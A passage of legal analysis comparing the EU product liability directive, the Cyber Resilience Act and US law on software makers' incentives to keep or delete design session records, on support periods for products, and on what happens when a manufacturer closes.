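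The directive gives a company a reason to keep design records, because they may be its best evidence for rebutting a presumption. But it also gives the company a reason to delete them, because a court could order it to hand them to the injured worker. The session record from 2027, for example, might contain the sentence "start-up gap accepts commands from anyone, leave for now". If the company had deleted its session records every ninety days, it would no longer have this one to disclose.

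The presumption for complex products partly addresses this, since a claimant can win without the company's documents, and the company then has nothing to defend itself with. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires some core documentation, so a company can't lawfully record nothing. But neither law penalises a company for routinely deleting session records before anyone has made a claim, so a cautious lawyer might well recommend keeping a tidy technical file and deleting everything else soon. The Commission could change this without a new law, because the Act allows it to add to the required documentation as technology develops. Requiring session records for safety-related code seems a reasonable use of that power, although they would be expensive to review and could contain trade secrets.

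Companies might also respond to these duties by ending products early. The Act limits this by tying the support period to how long the product is expected to be used, requiring manufacturers to document how they chose the period, and letting the Commission set minimums for types of product where manufacturers have chosen inadequate periods. Under the directive, a manufacturer that could still supply a safety update may be liable for not doing so, even after its announced support has ended. But neither law can make a company stay in business. The Act requires a manufacturer that closes to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, but not to find anyone to take over the code.

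The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 2023, companies seeking approval for connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling security faults and a list of software components, but federal law sets no comparable support period for most other software. Product liability is mainly state law, and state courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Injured people have broad rights to demand documents before a trial, and a company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records after that point, a federal court can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. Routinely deleting session records before any dispute is therefore usually low-risk in the United States too.
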